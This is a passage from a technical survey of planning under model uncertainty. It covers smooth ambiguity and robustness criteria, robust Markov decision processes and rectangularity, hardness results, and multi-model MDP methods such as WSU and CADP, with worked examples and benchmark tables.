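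A drawback of the rule is that a wide set may reflect either great doubt or great caution. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, separate the two by keeping one weighting and transforming the returns. Their planner maximises

Σₘ λₘ φ(Vₘ(π)),

where φ is an increasing function. The weights λ express her beliefs, and the shape of φ expresses her attitude to model uncertainty. A straight line gives plain averaging. If φ is concave, a loss of return in a bad model matters more than an equal gain in a good one. The economist Larry Epstein later disputed that the model achieves this separation. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, a reply to him, maintains that his thought experiments pose no difficulty for it.

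One choice Klibanoff and colleagues discuss is φ(x) = −(1/α)e^(−αx), where a larger α means more aversion to model uncertainty. For each of the three actions, the table shows the sure payoff that the planner would consider equally good under this rule.

| α | a (10 or −4) | b (2 or 2) | c (5 or 0) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | a |
| 0.01 | 2.76 | 2 | 2.47 | a |
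| 0.05 | 1.80 | 2 | 2.34 | c |
| 0.2 | −0.83 | 2 | 1.90 | b |
| infinite (worst case) | −4 | 2 | 0 | b |

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent start from a single reference model P₀ that the planner trusts only approximately. She evaluates a policy under the least favourable alternative P, but alternatives far from P₀ incur a penalty:

min over P of { expected return under P + θ R(P ‖ P₀) }.

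R is relative entropy, the mean under P of ln(P/P₀). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. A large θ means the planner trusts her reference model, and a small θ means she takes distant alternatives seriously. Relative entropy is infinite if P gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under the reference model P₀, so this rule gives no protection against such events.

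### Aversion to model uncertainty in a Markov decision process

Bäuerle and Rieder (2019), in *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity*, apply these ideas to sequential problems. The transition probabilities and costs depend on an unknown parameter, which stays fixed, and the planner has a prior over its values. Her policy can use the whole history. For an ensemble with weights λₘ, if Cₘ(π) is the policy's expected cost in model m, she minimises

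(1/γ) ln Σₘ λₘ e^(γCₘ(π)).

If costs are treated as negative returns, this is the exponential version of the smooth model, with γ in place of α. For small γ, it is close to the average cost plus γ/2 times the variance of the expected cost across models. It therefore penalises variation between models but not randomness within each model. As γ approaches zero, the planner becomes an ordinary Bayesian, and as γ grows without limit, she plans for the worst case.

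In an equivalent form of the criterion, the planner acts as if an opponent could shift the weights from λ to μ to raise her cost, but incurred a penalty of (1/γ) R(μ ‖ λ) for doing so. Hansen and Sargent's penalty applies to the probability distribution of the whole process. Here it applies only to the weights, so the opponent can make a bad model more likely but cannot add a new one.

Bäuerle and Rieder prove that, under certain continuity and compactness conditions, the result is the same if the opponent chooses the weights first. The best policy is then the one that is optimal for an ordinary Bayesian with a more pessimistic prior. They obtain the same structure when CVaR replaces the exponential formula.

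For example, the pessimistic weights for the three actions at α = 0.05 are 0.44 on model 1 and 0.56 on model 2. With these weights, c has a mean of 2.19, compared with 2.13 for a and 2 for b, so a planner who averaged the models using them would also choose c. But she could not have specified the weights in advance, because they depend on the payoffs as well as on her beliefs.

### What happens when the planner learns something

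Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* that Ellsberg's choices look reasonable only if nobody learns anything before the bet is settled. Their main example, adapted to use Ellsberg's colours and a $10 prize, is as follows.

A planner uses the maxmin rule and considers every mixture of black and yellow possible. She wins the prize if the ball is yellow. If it is not, she is told so and can then bet on red or black. Before the draw she plans to bet on black, since this amounts to bet IV, which wins with probability 2/3 in every mixture. Betting on red would amount to bet III, which might win with a probability of only 1/3.

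She then hears that the ball is not yellow, and updates each mixture by Bayes' rule. The probability of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and black's is between 0 and 2/3. Red has the better worst case, so she abandons her plan and bets on red.

If she does not foresee this reversal, she can lose money for certain. She might pay a small fee for the chance to carry out bet IV and end up with bet III, which she could have had for nothing. If she does foresee it, she will pay up to $3.33 not to hear the news, because bet IV is worth $6.67 to her and bet III $3.33. A Bayesian never pays to avoid information in a problem like this.

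She could instead make herself follow the plan, but then her choice depends on money she has already spent. Suppose that yellow pays nothing unless she buys that extra prize before the draw. At a price of $3 she buys it, and if the ball is not yellow she bets on black. At any price above $3.33 she declines, and if the ball is not yellow she bets on red. She faces the same choice between red and black in both cases, since the prize for yellow no longer matters.

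Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that Ellsberg's choices are a mistake. In everyday life the person offering a bet may have rigged the odds, and people apply the same sensible suspicion to an urn that nobody has manipulated. On this view, caution about model uncertainty is justified when an opponent may be influencing the outcome, but not when the uncertainty comes from nature.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the examples show a trade-off rather than irrationality. A theorist would like to allow any attitude to ambiguity, to have people judge each decision only by what can still happen, and to have them carry out their plans. He argues that any two of these are compatible but all three are not. A planner who refuses information does so to commit herself to her plan, because the news would lead her to change it later. If she could commit herself in some other way,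 the information would do her no harm. He agrees, however, that a planner who fails to foresee her own reversals, and so loses money for certain, is not rational.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a compromise that limits which sets of priors are allowed, so that plans and later choices agree. This is the idea behind rectangularity, the assumption that the worst case may be chosen separately at each step. In the urn, the probability of yellow would range from 0 to 2/3 and, independently, the probability of red given "not yellow" from 1/3 to 1. The planner now intends from the start to bet on red, and she later does so. But this consistency requires her to ignore her knowledge that the urn has 60 black or yellow balls, because the enlarged set includes cases where it has none. Bet IV's worst case therefore falls from $6.67 to zero, and she no longer prefers it to bet III.

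These reversals matter if a planner repeats the worst-case calculation along the way, but they do not arise if she computes a policy once, including its instructions for responding to evidence, and then follows it.

### Regret and irrelevant options

Rules based on the worst model are sensitive to which models are in the set. Suppose the planner with three actions adds a third model in which every action does badly, with a yielding −20, b −20.5 and c −20.2. The maximin choice changes from b to a over a difference of half a unit, even if the third model has only a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

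Minimax regret, which Savage proposed for such cases, is less vulnerable to this. Regret in the third model never exceeds 0.5, so the maximum regrets are still 6 for a, 8 for b and 5 for c, and the planner still chooses c. The best argument for minimax regret is that a model in which no policy can do well gives little reason to prefer one policy to another.

The main objection is that regret can depend on options the planner would never take. Adding an action d to the two original models, with a payoff of −10 in model 1 and 9 in model 2, raises the best payoff in model 2 from 2 to 9. The maximum regret rises to 13 for a and 9 for c, stays at 8 for b, and is 20 for d. The planner therefore switches from c to b because d was added, even though d is the worst of the four actions by her own criterion.

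Ellsberg observes that regret rules obey the sure-thing principle, because when only two acts are available, an event in which both have the same outcome adds no regret. The rules violate the axiom of complete ordering instead, because the ranking of two acts can depend on which other acts are available.

This objection is weaker when the laws of the system determine what is possible, because the set of policies is then not arbitrary and the best achievable return in each model is a fact about the system. The objection is stronger when an analyst decides which policies to search, since adding a more elaborate kind of policy can change which of the simple ones looks best.

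### Averages and extreme losses

An improbable model can also dominate an average if it predicts a bad enough result. Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent's *The Conquest of U.S. Inflation* (2005) uses this to explain why the US Federal Reserve was slow to bring down inflation in the 1970s. In the paper's account, the Fed weighed three models of the link between inflation and unemployment and updated their probabilities as data arrived. The evidence came to strongly favour the model in which higher inflation brings no lasting fall in unemployment, which implied that inflation should be kept low. But the other two models predicted such terrible results from low inflation that they continued to dominate the average.

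Suppose, for example, that low inflation causes a loss of 1 in a model with probability 0.98 and 1,000 in a rival model with probability 0.02, while continued high inflation causes a loss of 10 in both. The average loss from low inflation is 20.98, of which the improbable model contributes 20, so a planner who minimises the average loss keeps inflation high. A planner who minimises the worst-case loss or the maximum regret makes the same choice.

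With enough evidence against the rival model, a planner who averages eventually switches to low inflation, once the rival's probability falls below about 0.9 per cent. Under the other two rules, the planner never switches while the rival stays in the set. But if the improbable model predicts an unlimited loss, even the planner who averages won't switch unless the evidence rules that model out with certainty. In such cases, checking whether the extreme prediction is credible is more useful than choosing between decision rules.

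Cogley and Sargent reconstruct how the bank might have reasoned. They show that averaging could produce the delay, but not that policymakers thought this way.

### When every model may be wrong

All of these rules except Hansen and Sargent's assume that one of the models in the set is right. Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci drop this assumption in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*. Their rule starts from a set of models that the planner has reason to take seriously, but lets the truth lie outside it. In the notation used here, she maximises

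min over P of { expected utility under P + θ minₘ R(P ‖ Pₘ) }.

The penalty depends on the distance from P to the nearest model in the set. When θ is very large, the rule becomes maxmin over the models in the set. With a single model in the set, the penalty becomes Hansen and Sargent's.

Suppose a bet pays 1 for a success, and the chance of success is 0.6 under one model and 0.4 under another. The worst-case value is 0.4. The new rule values the bet at 0.39 with θ = 10 and at 0.29 with θ = 1. With θ = 1, the least favourable distribution has a success chance of about 0.2, which is lower than in either model. A planner who trusts her models less is therefore more cautious than one who plans for the worst model.

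*Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) formulates preferences for dynamic problems that combine doubt about which model is right with doubt about whether any of them is. The planner must still choose θ, which sets how far from her models she is prepared to look. The formula does not estimate how wrong those models are likely to be.

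## How is a worst-case policy computed, and when is it too cautious?

A policy's worst-case performance over a short list of models is easy to calculate. Finding the policy with the best worst case is much harder, because changing the policy can change which model is worst. The standard method simplifies the problem by allowing a different worst case in each state. For many kinds of model set, this makes planning nearly as fast as with a single known model, but the resulting policy can guard against combinations of transition probabilities that no plausible model contains.

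### A game against an adversary

A robust Markov decision process has the usual states, actions and rewards, but it replaces known transition probabilities with a set of possible ones, called the uncertainty set. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea back to 1973. Its modern form comes from Iyengar (2005) and from Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005). Denton, in *Optimization of Markov Decision Processes with Model Ambiguity*, describes the problem as a two-player game in which the planner selects actions to maximise her expected return and an adversary selects transition probabilities to minimise it. Planning against this hypothetical adversary gives the planner a lower bound on her expected return that holds whichever member of the set is right.

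Let P(s, a) be the set of possible distributions over the next state after action a in state s. The robust Bellman equation is

v(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ min over p in P(s, a) of Σₛ′ p(s′) v(s′) },

where v(s) is the best return that the planner can guarantee from state s onwards. The only change from the ordinary Bellman equation is the minimum over p.

Suppose that from next year onwards a sound car is worth 12 to its owner, a worn one 10 and a broken one 2. Her car is worn. If she leaves it alone, it breaks down with a probability between 0.1 and 0.5, and otherwise stays worn. The adversary picks 0.5, so leaving it is worth 6. A repair costs 3 and makes the car sound with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and otherwise leaves it worn. The adversary picks 0.7, so the repair is worth 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 10 − 3 = 8.4, and she repairs the car. With the most favourable probabilities,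 leaving it would be worth 9.2 and a repair 8.8, so she would leave it.

The values 12, 10 and 2 come from the same calculation for the following year, so she works backwards from the last year. If there is no last year, she can start from any guess at the values and apply the equation repeatedly. Grand-Clément proves that each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ.

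### Why the states can be solved separately

Solving one state at a time works only if the adversary's separate choices together form a single model in the set. Rectangularity guarantees this. In its strictest form, (s, a)-rectangularity, the set contains every combination of the distributions that its members assign to each state and action, so the adversary's choice for a worn car does not limit its choice for a sound one. The worst choices in each state therefore form a model in the set, and no other member can be worse. Without rectangularity, the equation still has a solution, but that solution may be lower than any return the planner could face.

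A weaker form, s-rectangularity, lets the adversary choose separately for each state but not for each action. Suppose one of two doors leads to a prize of 1 and the other to nothing, and the planner does not know which. If the adversary can choose separately for each door, both may lead to nothing, and the guaranteed return is 0. If it must choose for the state as a whole, one door always has the prize, so tossing a coin guarantees an expected return of 0.5. The planner may therefore need to randomise, and must solve a small game at each state instead of just comparing actions. The set must also be convex (contain all mixtures of its members), or a policy that learns from earlier outcomes may do better than any fixed rule for each state.

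Under these conditions, the adversary does no better by changing the probabilities during a run, because keeping them fixed is already among its best strategies. Rectangular planning therefore does not use the fact that the true model stays fixed, and it would give the same answer if the probabilities could change at every step.

Grand-Clément also shows that s-rectangularity is the weakest condition of its kind. The robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the uncertainty set is s-rectangular after adding all mixtures of its members.

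### What happens without rectangularity

Denton reports that Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved the problem NP-hard for general uncertainty sets. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits the same work with introducing s-rectangular sets and proving them tractable.

Even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be hard. Grand-Clément gives a proof adapted from Joel Goh and colleagues, in which a traveller moves between towns on one-way roads and earns 1 whenever she is in her home town. An adversary sets the probability of taking each road and wants to keep her away from home. The adversary can't set each town's probabilities independently, because the probabilities on the roads into each town must sum to one, as must those on the roads out of it. The adversary's best choice is a tour that visits every other town exactly once before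 returning home. Deciding whether a map has such a tour is NP-hard, so finding the worst case is at least as hard.

When the list of models is short, it is easy to find the worst case of a fixed policy but still hard to find the policy with the best worst case. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves this with only two models, for Markov policies that do not randomise. The proof uses the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal totals. At each step, the planner's action decides whether the next number counts as a cost in one model or in the other. The worst-case cost is the larger of the two totals, so finding the best policy means finding the most even split. Randomising makes this problem easy, because a coin toss at every step equalises the expected costs. But the paper also gives a problem in which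 a search among randomised policies can get stuck at a policy that is better than all its neighbours but not the best overall. Grand-Clément notes that the two-model problem is still NP-hard when the policy can use the whole history.

Uncertain rewards are easier to handle if the models share their transition probabilities, because linear programming can then find the best worst-case policy over a finite list. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that if the transitions are uncertain too, even when they are (s, a)-rectangular, finding even an approximately optimal policy for a finite list of cost functions is NP-hard. In the proof, each cost function has its own worst-case transitions, so the planner in effect faces a list of complete models again.

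### What rectangularity costs

Suppose a task has two steps and succeeds only if both do. The steps' success chances are 0.9 and 0.5 in model A, and 0.5 and 0.9 in model B. In both models the task succeeds with probability 0.45.

A planner using the robust Bellman equation starts from the second step. Its lowest chance of success is 0.5, in model A, so reaching it is worth 0.5. The first step's lowest chance is also 0.5, but in model B, so the whole task is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This is too low, because neither model has both steps at their worst. The averaged model gives each step a chance of 0.7, so the task is worth 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is higher than its value in either model.

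If the alternative is a sure 0.4, the task is better in both models, but the rectangular planner declines it and loses 0.05 on average whichever model is right. The same mistake occurs for any sure amount between 0.25 and 0.45. A planner using the averaged model makes the opposite mistake between 0.45 and 0.49, attempting the task although the sure amount is better in both models.

The rectangular error compounds in longer tasks. If success requires five such pairs of steps in a row, the chance is about 0.018 in both models but 0.001 in the rectangular worst case, which is too low by a factor of 19. The averaged model gives 0.028.

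Rectangularity adds no extra caution if the same model is worst in every state. The two mechanics put a worn car's yearly chance of a breakdown at 10 and 50 per cent. The second estimate is worse every year, so the rectangular worst case is the second mechanic's model. The policy can become too cautious when different models are worst in different states.

Even if the probabilities in different states really are independent, the worst case may be very unlikely. If each step's chance is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, two steps are both at their worst a quarter of the time, but ten steps are all at their worst only about once in a thousand. Denton criticises the common practice of giving each probability its own interval because it protects against the unlikely case where all the parameters take their worst values at once, and because it can discard known structure in the transition probabilities.

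Su and Petrik likewise describe rectangular policies as overly conservative, with poor returns when model errors are small. *Markov Decision Processes under Model Uncertainty* (Neufeld, Sester and Šikić, 2023) extends the robust Bellman equation to continuous states and applies it to portfolios of S&P 500 shares. Here, however, the robust strategies outperformed comparable non-robust ones when the market was volatile or falling. Rectangularity is also a more natural assumption for a market, where the probabilities may well change over time, than for a system with one fixed but unknown model.

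### Less cautious uncertainty sets

Limiting how many probabilities can be bad at once can make the policy less cautious. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, which Grand-Clément describes, the adversary can depart from a set of reference probabilities at most k times in a run. The planner adds the number of past departures to the state and can then solve the enlarged problem with a robust Bellman equation. In the two-step task, if the reference chance is 0.9 at each step and the adversary can lower one of them to 0.5, the worst case is 0.45, the same as in models A and B.

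The drawback is that the planner must observe the probabilities the adversary has used, not just the outcomes. This does not matter in the two-step task, because the planner has no decisions left after the start. In most applications, however, nobody can observe a probability directly. The same requirement applies to k-rectangular sets, a generalisation in which the probabilities revealed so far can leave at most k different sets of possibilities for the remaining states. The enlarged problem then has at most k times as many states.

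Another approach gives the adversary a shared budget for errors across all states. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows that the general hardness result for evaluating a fixed policy does not apply when the budget limits the Lp norm of the errors, a standard measure of their total size. It also provides evaluation algorithms that improved considerably on brute force in experiments. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of the errors, while the L2 norm takes the square root of the sum of their squares. The table applies both norms to the two-step task, measuring errors as reductions from 0.9.

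| What the adversary can do | Worst-case chance of success | Choice against a sure 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose model A or model B | 0.45 | Task |
| Choose each step's chance from either model | 0.25 | Sure amount |
| Lower one step to 0.5 | 0.45 | Task |
| Make reductions with an L1 total of 0.4 | 0.45 | Task |
| Make reductions with an L2 total of 0.4 | 0.38 | Sure amount |

The two budgets lead to different choices because the L2 budget allows a reduction of 0.28 at both steps, while the L1 budget allows only 0.2. The planner therefore has to justify the shape of the set as well as its size.

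Some non-rectangular sets leave the planner as cautious as a rectangular set would. In an r-rectangular set, the transition probabilities are known mixtures of r unknown distributions, so many states can share a source of uncertainty. If rewards do not depend on the next state, the problem is tractable, but Grand-Clément proves that every policy that depends only on the current state then has the same worst case as under the (s, a)-rectangular set with the same range of probabilities for each state and action. If rewards do depend on the next state, evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard even with one unknown distribution.

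### Percentile and soft-robust objectives

The remaining remedies keep the list of models and change the objective. Delage and Mannor's percentile criterion maximises the return that a policy reaches with a chosen probability:

maximise z over π and z, subject to Pr( Vₘ(π) ≥ z ) ≥ 1 − ε,

where the probability comes from the weights on the models. With ε = 0.05, the planner wants the highest return that she can expect to reach in models with a total weight of at least 95 per cent.

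The criterion doesn't account for how bad the outcomes are in the models the planner disregards. In the earlier example, action a yields 10 or −4, b yields 2 in both models and c yields 5 or 0, with equal weights. At ε = 0.5 the planner may disregard one of the models, so she chooses a despite the possible loss of 4. At any smaller ε both models count, and she switches to b without ever choosing the compromise, c.

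If the uncertainty set of a robust Markov decision process contains the true model with probability 1 − ε, the robust policy earns at least its calculated worst case with at least that probability. But a rectangular set contains the true model only if the range for every state-action pair contains the true values. With 100 independent pairs, each range must do so with a probability of about 99.95 per cent to give 95 per cent coverage overall, so the ranges have to be wide. They may be wider, and the policy more cautious, than necessary, because a policy can earn its calculated worst case even when the true model lies outside the set.

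Soft-robust objectives use the weights to balance average and worst-case performance. One example is (1 − κ) A(π) + κ CVaR(π; ε), where κ lies between 0 and 1, A is average performance and CVaR is the mean return over the worst fraction ε of models. Unlike the percentile criterion, CVaR depends on how low the returns are in those worst models.

Su and Petrik report that almost all these formulations are intractable. CVaR is intractable because its two extremes, average and worst-case performance, are both NP-hard to maximise over non-randomised Markov policies. Researchers therefore use approximations or train neural networks, as Rajeswaran and colleagues did for CVaR.

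Distributional robustness can be tractable, but in its usual form it again means planning on averaged models. In Xu and Mannor's version, the planner has a set of possible distributions over models and guards against the worst distribution. They assume that the system draws new transition probabilities at every step, independently for each state. Grand-Clément shows that only the mean of each distribution then matters, so the problem becomes an ordinary robust one over a set of averaged models. This protects the planner against having the wrong weights, but for any given weights she still plans as if the model were redrawn at each step, even if it stays the same. With equal weights on A and B, she would again value the two-step task at 0.49.

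### Minimax regret over a finite list

A policy's maximum regret is its largest shortfall, across all the models, from the best return achievable in each. It is easy to calculate once the planner has solved each model separately, but finding the policy that minimises it is difficult. In the number-splitting problem above, planning for either model alone achieves zero cost in that model, so a policy's regret in each model equals its cost there. Finding the non-randomised Markov policy with the lowest maximum regret is therefore also NP-hard.

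In the two-step task, when the alternative is a sure 0.4, attempting the task causes no regret in A or B and declining it causes a regret of 0.05 in both, so the planner attempts it. Using the rectangular set instead could make her too bold, because that set also includes a combination in which each step has a 0.9 chance of success and the task succeeds with probability 0.81. To avoid the regret of missing this outcome, she would choose the task over any sure amount up to 0.53, even though the task is worth only 0.45 in both original models.

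Denton describes a branch-and-bound method that finds the best non-randomised Markov policy for a finite list of models. It first solves each model separately, which usually gives a different policy for each. It then picks one state and time, tries each action there in turn as the common choice for all the models, and solves the models again. This gives the highest return that any policy with that action could earn in each model. For minimax regret, the gap between this return and the best possible return in each model is the lowest regret such a policy could have there. If the largest gap exceeds the maximum regret of a complete policy found earlier, the method discards every policy that includes that action. Otherwise it fixes another action and continues.

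The same search works for worst-case performance and the percentile criterion, because raising the return in one model never lowers either of them. It finds an exact answer but can take exponential time, so it suits problems small enough to write down in full.

### How much data robust learning needs

A planner who builds an uncertainty set around an estimated model also needs enough data for the estimate. Chen, Wang and Si (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, study robust learning when the goal is the highest long-run average reward. Ignoring logarithmic and constant factors, their two algorithms need

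|S| |A| t² / ε²

samples to come within ε of the best robust average reward. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and t is the mixing time, roughly how long the system takes to forget where it started.

Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data. This is usually true of estimation without robustness too, so adding robustness does not make the data requirement grow faster as the error shrinks. A system whose starting state affects it for twice as long also needs four times as much data.

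The guarantee applies only if the uncertainty set is small enough, so it does not establish how much performance would be lost by protecting against large errors. The planner also cannot use more data to work out how large the set should be if the set is meant to cover future changes in the system, since the samples come from the system as it is now.

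## How much does averaging cost when the models can be written down in full?

An analyst who can write down every state, action and transition probability can measure how much return is lost by averaging. She finds the best policy for the averaged model and the best policy for the ensemble, runs both in every model, and compares their average performance. In tests of this kind, averaging has lost anything from nothing to about half of the achievable return. The loss is usually small when the models are similar, but it can be large when they differ widely and the current state is strong evidence about which model is right.

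### One policy for several models

Steimle, working with David Kaufman and Brian Denton, calls a finite, weighted ensemble a multi-model Markov decision process. The models share the same states, actions and decision times, but their transition probabilities, rewards and starting states can differ. At about the same time, Peter Buchholz and Dimitri Scheftelowitsch proposed the same idea for problems with no last step, under the name "concurrent" Markov decision processes.

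Solving the mean value problem gives π̄, the best policy for the averaged model, while solving the weighted value problem gives the policy with the highest average performance A. The amount lost by averaging is the value of the stochastic solution:

VSS = max over π of A(π) − A(π̄).

The name comes from stochastic programming, a branch of operations research in which a planner commits to some decisions before learning which of several scenarios holds. Here the decision is the policy, and the scenarios are the models.

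The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the average gain from being told the right model before choosing a policy:

EVPI = Σₘ λₘ [ max over π of Vₘ(π) ] − max over π of A(π).

EVPI can be large even when averaging doesn't reduce the expected payoff. In the earlier example with three actions, the averaged model leads to action a, which has the highest mean payoff, 3, so the VSS is zero. But the best action differs between the models, and a planner who knew the right model would earn 10 or 2, a mean of 6, so the EVPI is 3.

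Steimle concentrates on Markov policies because doctors can turn them into guidelines that depend only on a patient's age and current readings. She proves that some deterministic Markov policy performs at least as well on average as any randomised one. With the rest of the policy fixed, average performance is linear in the action probabilities at any one state and time, so some single action is at least as good as any mixture.

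Finding the best Markov policy is nevertheless NP-hard, a result Steimle credits first to Le Tallec. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can be given values that satisfy every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". Each variable becomes a state and each clause becomes a model. The planner visits the variables in order and declares each one true or false. In each model, the run ends at no cost as soon as a declaration satisfies that model's clause, and the cost is 1 if none does. Any single model is easy, because one right declaration is enough. But a policy with an average cost of zero must satisfy every clause, so a planner who could always find the best policy could also solve the puzzle.

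Integer programming and the branch-and-bound method described in the previous section can solve small problems exactly. The worst-case running time of branch and bound grows linearly with the number of models, but exponentially with the number of states multiplied by the number of decision times. For larger problems, researchers use approximations.

### Weight-Select-Update

Steimle's approximation, Weight-Select-Update (WSU), works backwards from the last decision, like the standard method for a single model. The difference is that it keeps a separate value Vₘ(s) for every model. At each state, it first calculates what each action is worth in each model,

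qₘ(s, a) = rₘ(s, a) + Σₛ′ pₘ(s′ | s, a) Vₘ(s′),

and weights these values by λₘ. It then selects the action with the highest weighted total, updates every model's value for that action, and moves one step earlier.

WSU keeps the models' values separate, so it does not mix the models again at every step the way the averaged model does. With two models, putting more weight on one of them never lowers the WSU policy's return in that model.

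WSU can still choose badly because it uses the original weights λₘ in every state. Steimle proves this with a small counterexample, retold here as a job application. An applicant applies by letter or by form, and if she gets an interview, she talks about either her experience or her ideas. In Model 1, which has weight 0.8, either leads to an interview with probability 0.1, whether she sends a letter or a form, and the firm hires her only if she talks about her experience. In Model 2, which has weight 0.2, a letter leads to an interview with probability 0.9 and a form with probability 0.1, and the firm hires her only if she talks about her ideas. Getting the job gives a reward of 1.

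| Application | Interview | Return in model 1 | Return in model 2 | Average performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Ideas | 0 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Letter | Experience | 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Form | Ideas | 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Form | Experience | 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 |

WSU starts with the interview. At the original weights, talking about experience is worth 0.8 and talking about ideas is worth 0.2, so WSU selects talking about experience. A letter and a form are then equally good, and the policy earns 0.08, although 0.18 was possible.

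A planner using the averaged model also selects experience, along with a letter. In that model, she gets an interview with probability 0.26 and the job with probability 0.208, but her average performance across the models is again only 0.08. The VSS is therefore 0.1, more than half of what the best policy earns.

Both methods ignore the fact that getting an interview is evidence about which model is right. If the applicant sends a letter, the probability that model 1 is right and she gets an interview is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. For model 2 it is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If she gets an interview, the probability that model 2 is right is therefore about 69 per cent, so she should talk about her ideas.

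She can use this evidence without remembering anything. Different models make different states likely, so the state she is in at a given time is itself evidence about which model is right. A Markov policy can take this into account in advance, although it cannot respond to how a particular run reached that state.

### Letting the weights change

Coordinate Ascent Dynamic Programming (CADP), the method that Su and Petrik propose, replaces λₘ with a weight for each model, state and time. The weight bₘ,ₜ(s) is the probability that model m is right *and* that the system is in state s at time t. At the start it is λₘ times the probability of starting in s. After that, the planner calculates the weights forwards:

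bₘ,ₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ pₘ(s′ | s, πₜ(s)) bₘ,ₜ(s),

where πₜ(s) is the action that the policy takes in state s at time t. She can do this separately for each model, because the true model does not change during a run. The best action in s is then the one that maximises Σₘ bₘ,ₜ(s) qₘ(s, a).

The weights depend on earlier actions, but the best earlier actions depend on what the planner will do later. CADP deals with this by starting from a complete policy, such as the one from WSU, and calculating the weights forwards in time. It then works backwards, using those weights to choose a new action in each state. It repeats both passes until average performance stops rising.

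In the job example, suppose CADP starts from "letter, experience". The forward pass gives interview weights of 0.08 and 0.18, so the backward pass switches to ideas. It then compares the two kinds of application and keeps the letter, which is worth 0.18, against 0.02 for a form. CADP finds the best policy in one round.

If CADP starts from "form, experience", the interview weights are 0.08 and 0.02, so it keeps experience and stops at 0.08. To do better, the applicant would have to change both her application and her interview topic. WSU rates these two starting policies equally, so the final result here depends on how it breaks the tie.

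Su and Petrik prove that a round of CADP never lowers average performance, so a planner who starts from WSU's policy never ends up with a worse one. The method always stops eventually, but as the example shows, it may stop at a policy that isn't the best overall even though no single change can improve it. Each round takes about as long as solving every model once, although the number of rounds could in principle be exponential.

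### Test results

Su and Petrik compared the methods on five problems. For each, they sampled a set of equally weighted training models from a posterior distribution, computed policies, and measured their mean return on a separate sample of test models. The population problem, which models pest control, has 51 states, 5 actions and 1,000 training models, and a small version of it has 100 training models. River swim, a standard test of exploration, and inventory management each have 20 states and 100 training models. The HIV treatment problem has 4 states and 50 training models. The horizon was 15 decisions for HIV and 50 for the others.

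| Problem | Averaged model | WSU | CADP | Best policy for each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population control | −704 | −542 | −361 | −168 |
| Population control, small | −2,147 | −1,915 | −1,067 | −882 |
| River swim | 201 | 203 | 204 | 210 |
| Inventory | 323 | 323 | 323 | 332 |
| HIV (thousands) | 42 | 42 | 42 | 53 |

The last column gives the mean return of a planner who knows which model is right, so it is an upper limit that perhaps no single policy can reach.

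In both versions of population control, the averaged model's policy loses about twice as much as CADP's. In the small version, the averaged model's policy falls 1,265 units short of the upper limit. Keeping the models separate, as WSU does, recovers 232 of those units, and adjusting the weights recovers another 848. CADP's returns also vary less in this version, with a standard deviation of 1,986 against 3,577 for the averaged model.

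In the other three problems, averaging lost almost no return relative to CADP. The HIV results show that this can happen even when the best treatment differs between models. Knowing the right model there would raise the return by about 11,000, but none of the three methods achieved any of that gain. Equal returns do not prove that the averaged model's policy is the best Markov policy, however, because CADP guarantees only a local maximum.

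The extra computing time was modest in absolute terms. Run times for 50 decisions, in minutes, were as follows.

| Problem | Averaged model | WSU | CADP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population control | 27.60 | 33.65 | 69.66 |
| Population control, small | 0.36 | 0.95 | 5.39 |
| River swim | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Inventory | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| HIV | 0.0002 | 0.0016 | 0.0053 |

Su and Petrik describe CADP as 3 to 10 times slower than solving the averaged model, but the ratios calculated from these figures range from about 2.5 to 26. The largest ratio is for the HIV problem, where CADP took only a third of a second.

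WSU did better in Steimle's earlier tests on small random problems, most of which had about four states, actions, models and decisions. Its policy was never more than 1 per cent below the exact solution, and on average it was less than 0.01 per cent below. The averaged model's policy fell short by 3.5 per cent on average and 51.9 per cent in the worst case. The population results show that WSU does not perform this well on every larger problem. With only four decisions, the weights have less time to drift from their starting values.

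### How the cost grows with the spread of the models

*Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models*, by Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues, tests when averaging is safe by varying how much the models disagree. The test problem is machine maintenance, where the owner chooses between doing nothing and several levels of repair. Each of the 480 test cases has 5, 10 or 20 models, and every model's transition probabilities are drawn at random around the same central values.

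A "concentration" setting of 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 controlled how much the models differed, with higher values making them more similar. For a transition probability with a mean of 0.8, the standard deviation across models is about 0.04 at a concentration of 100, 0.12 at 10, 0.28 at 1 and 0.38 at 0.1. The largest possible standard deviation for that mean is 0.4, which occurs when the probability is 1 in some models and 0 in the rest.

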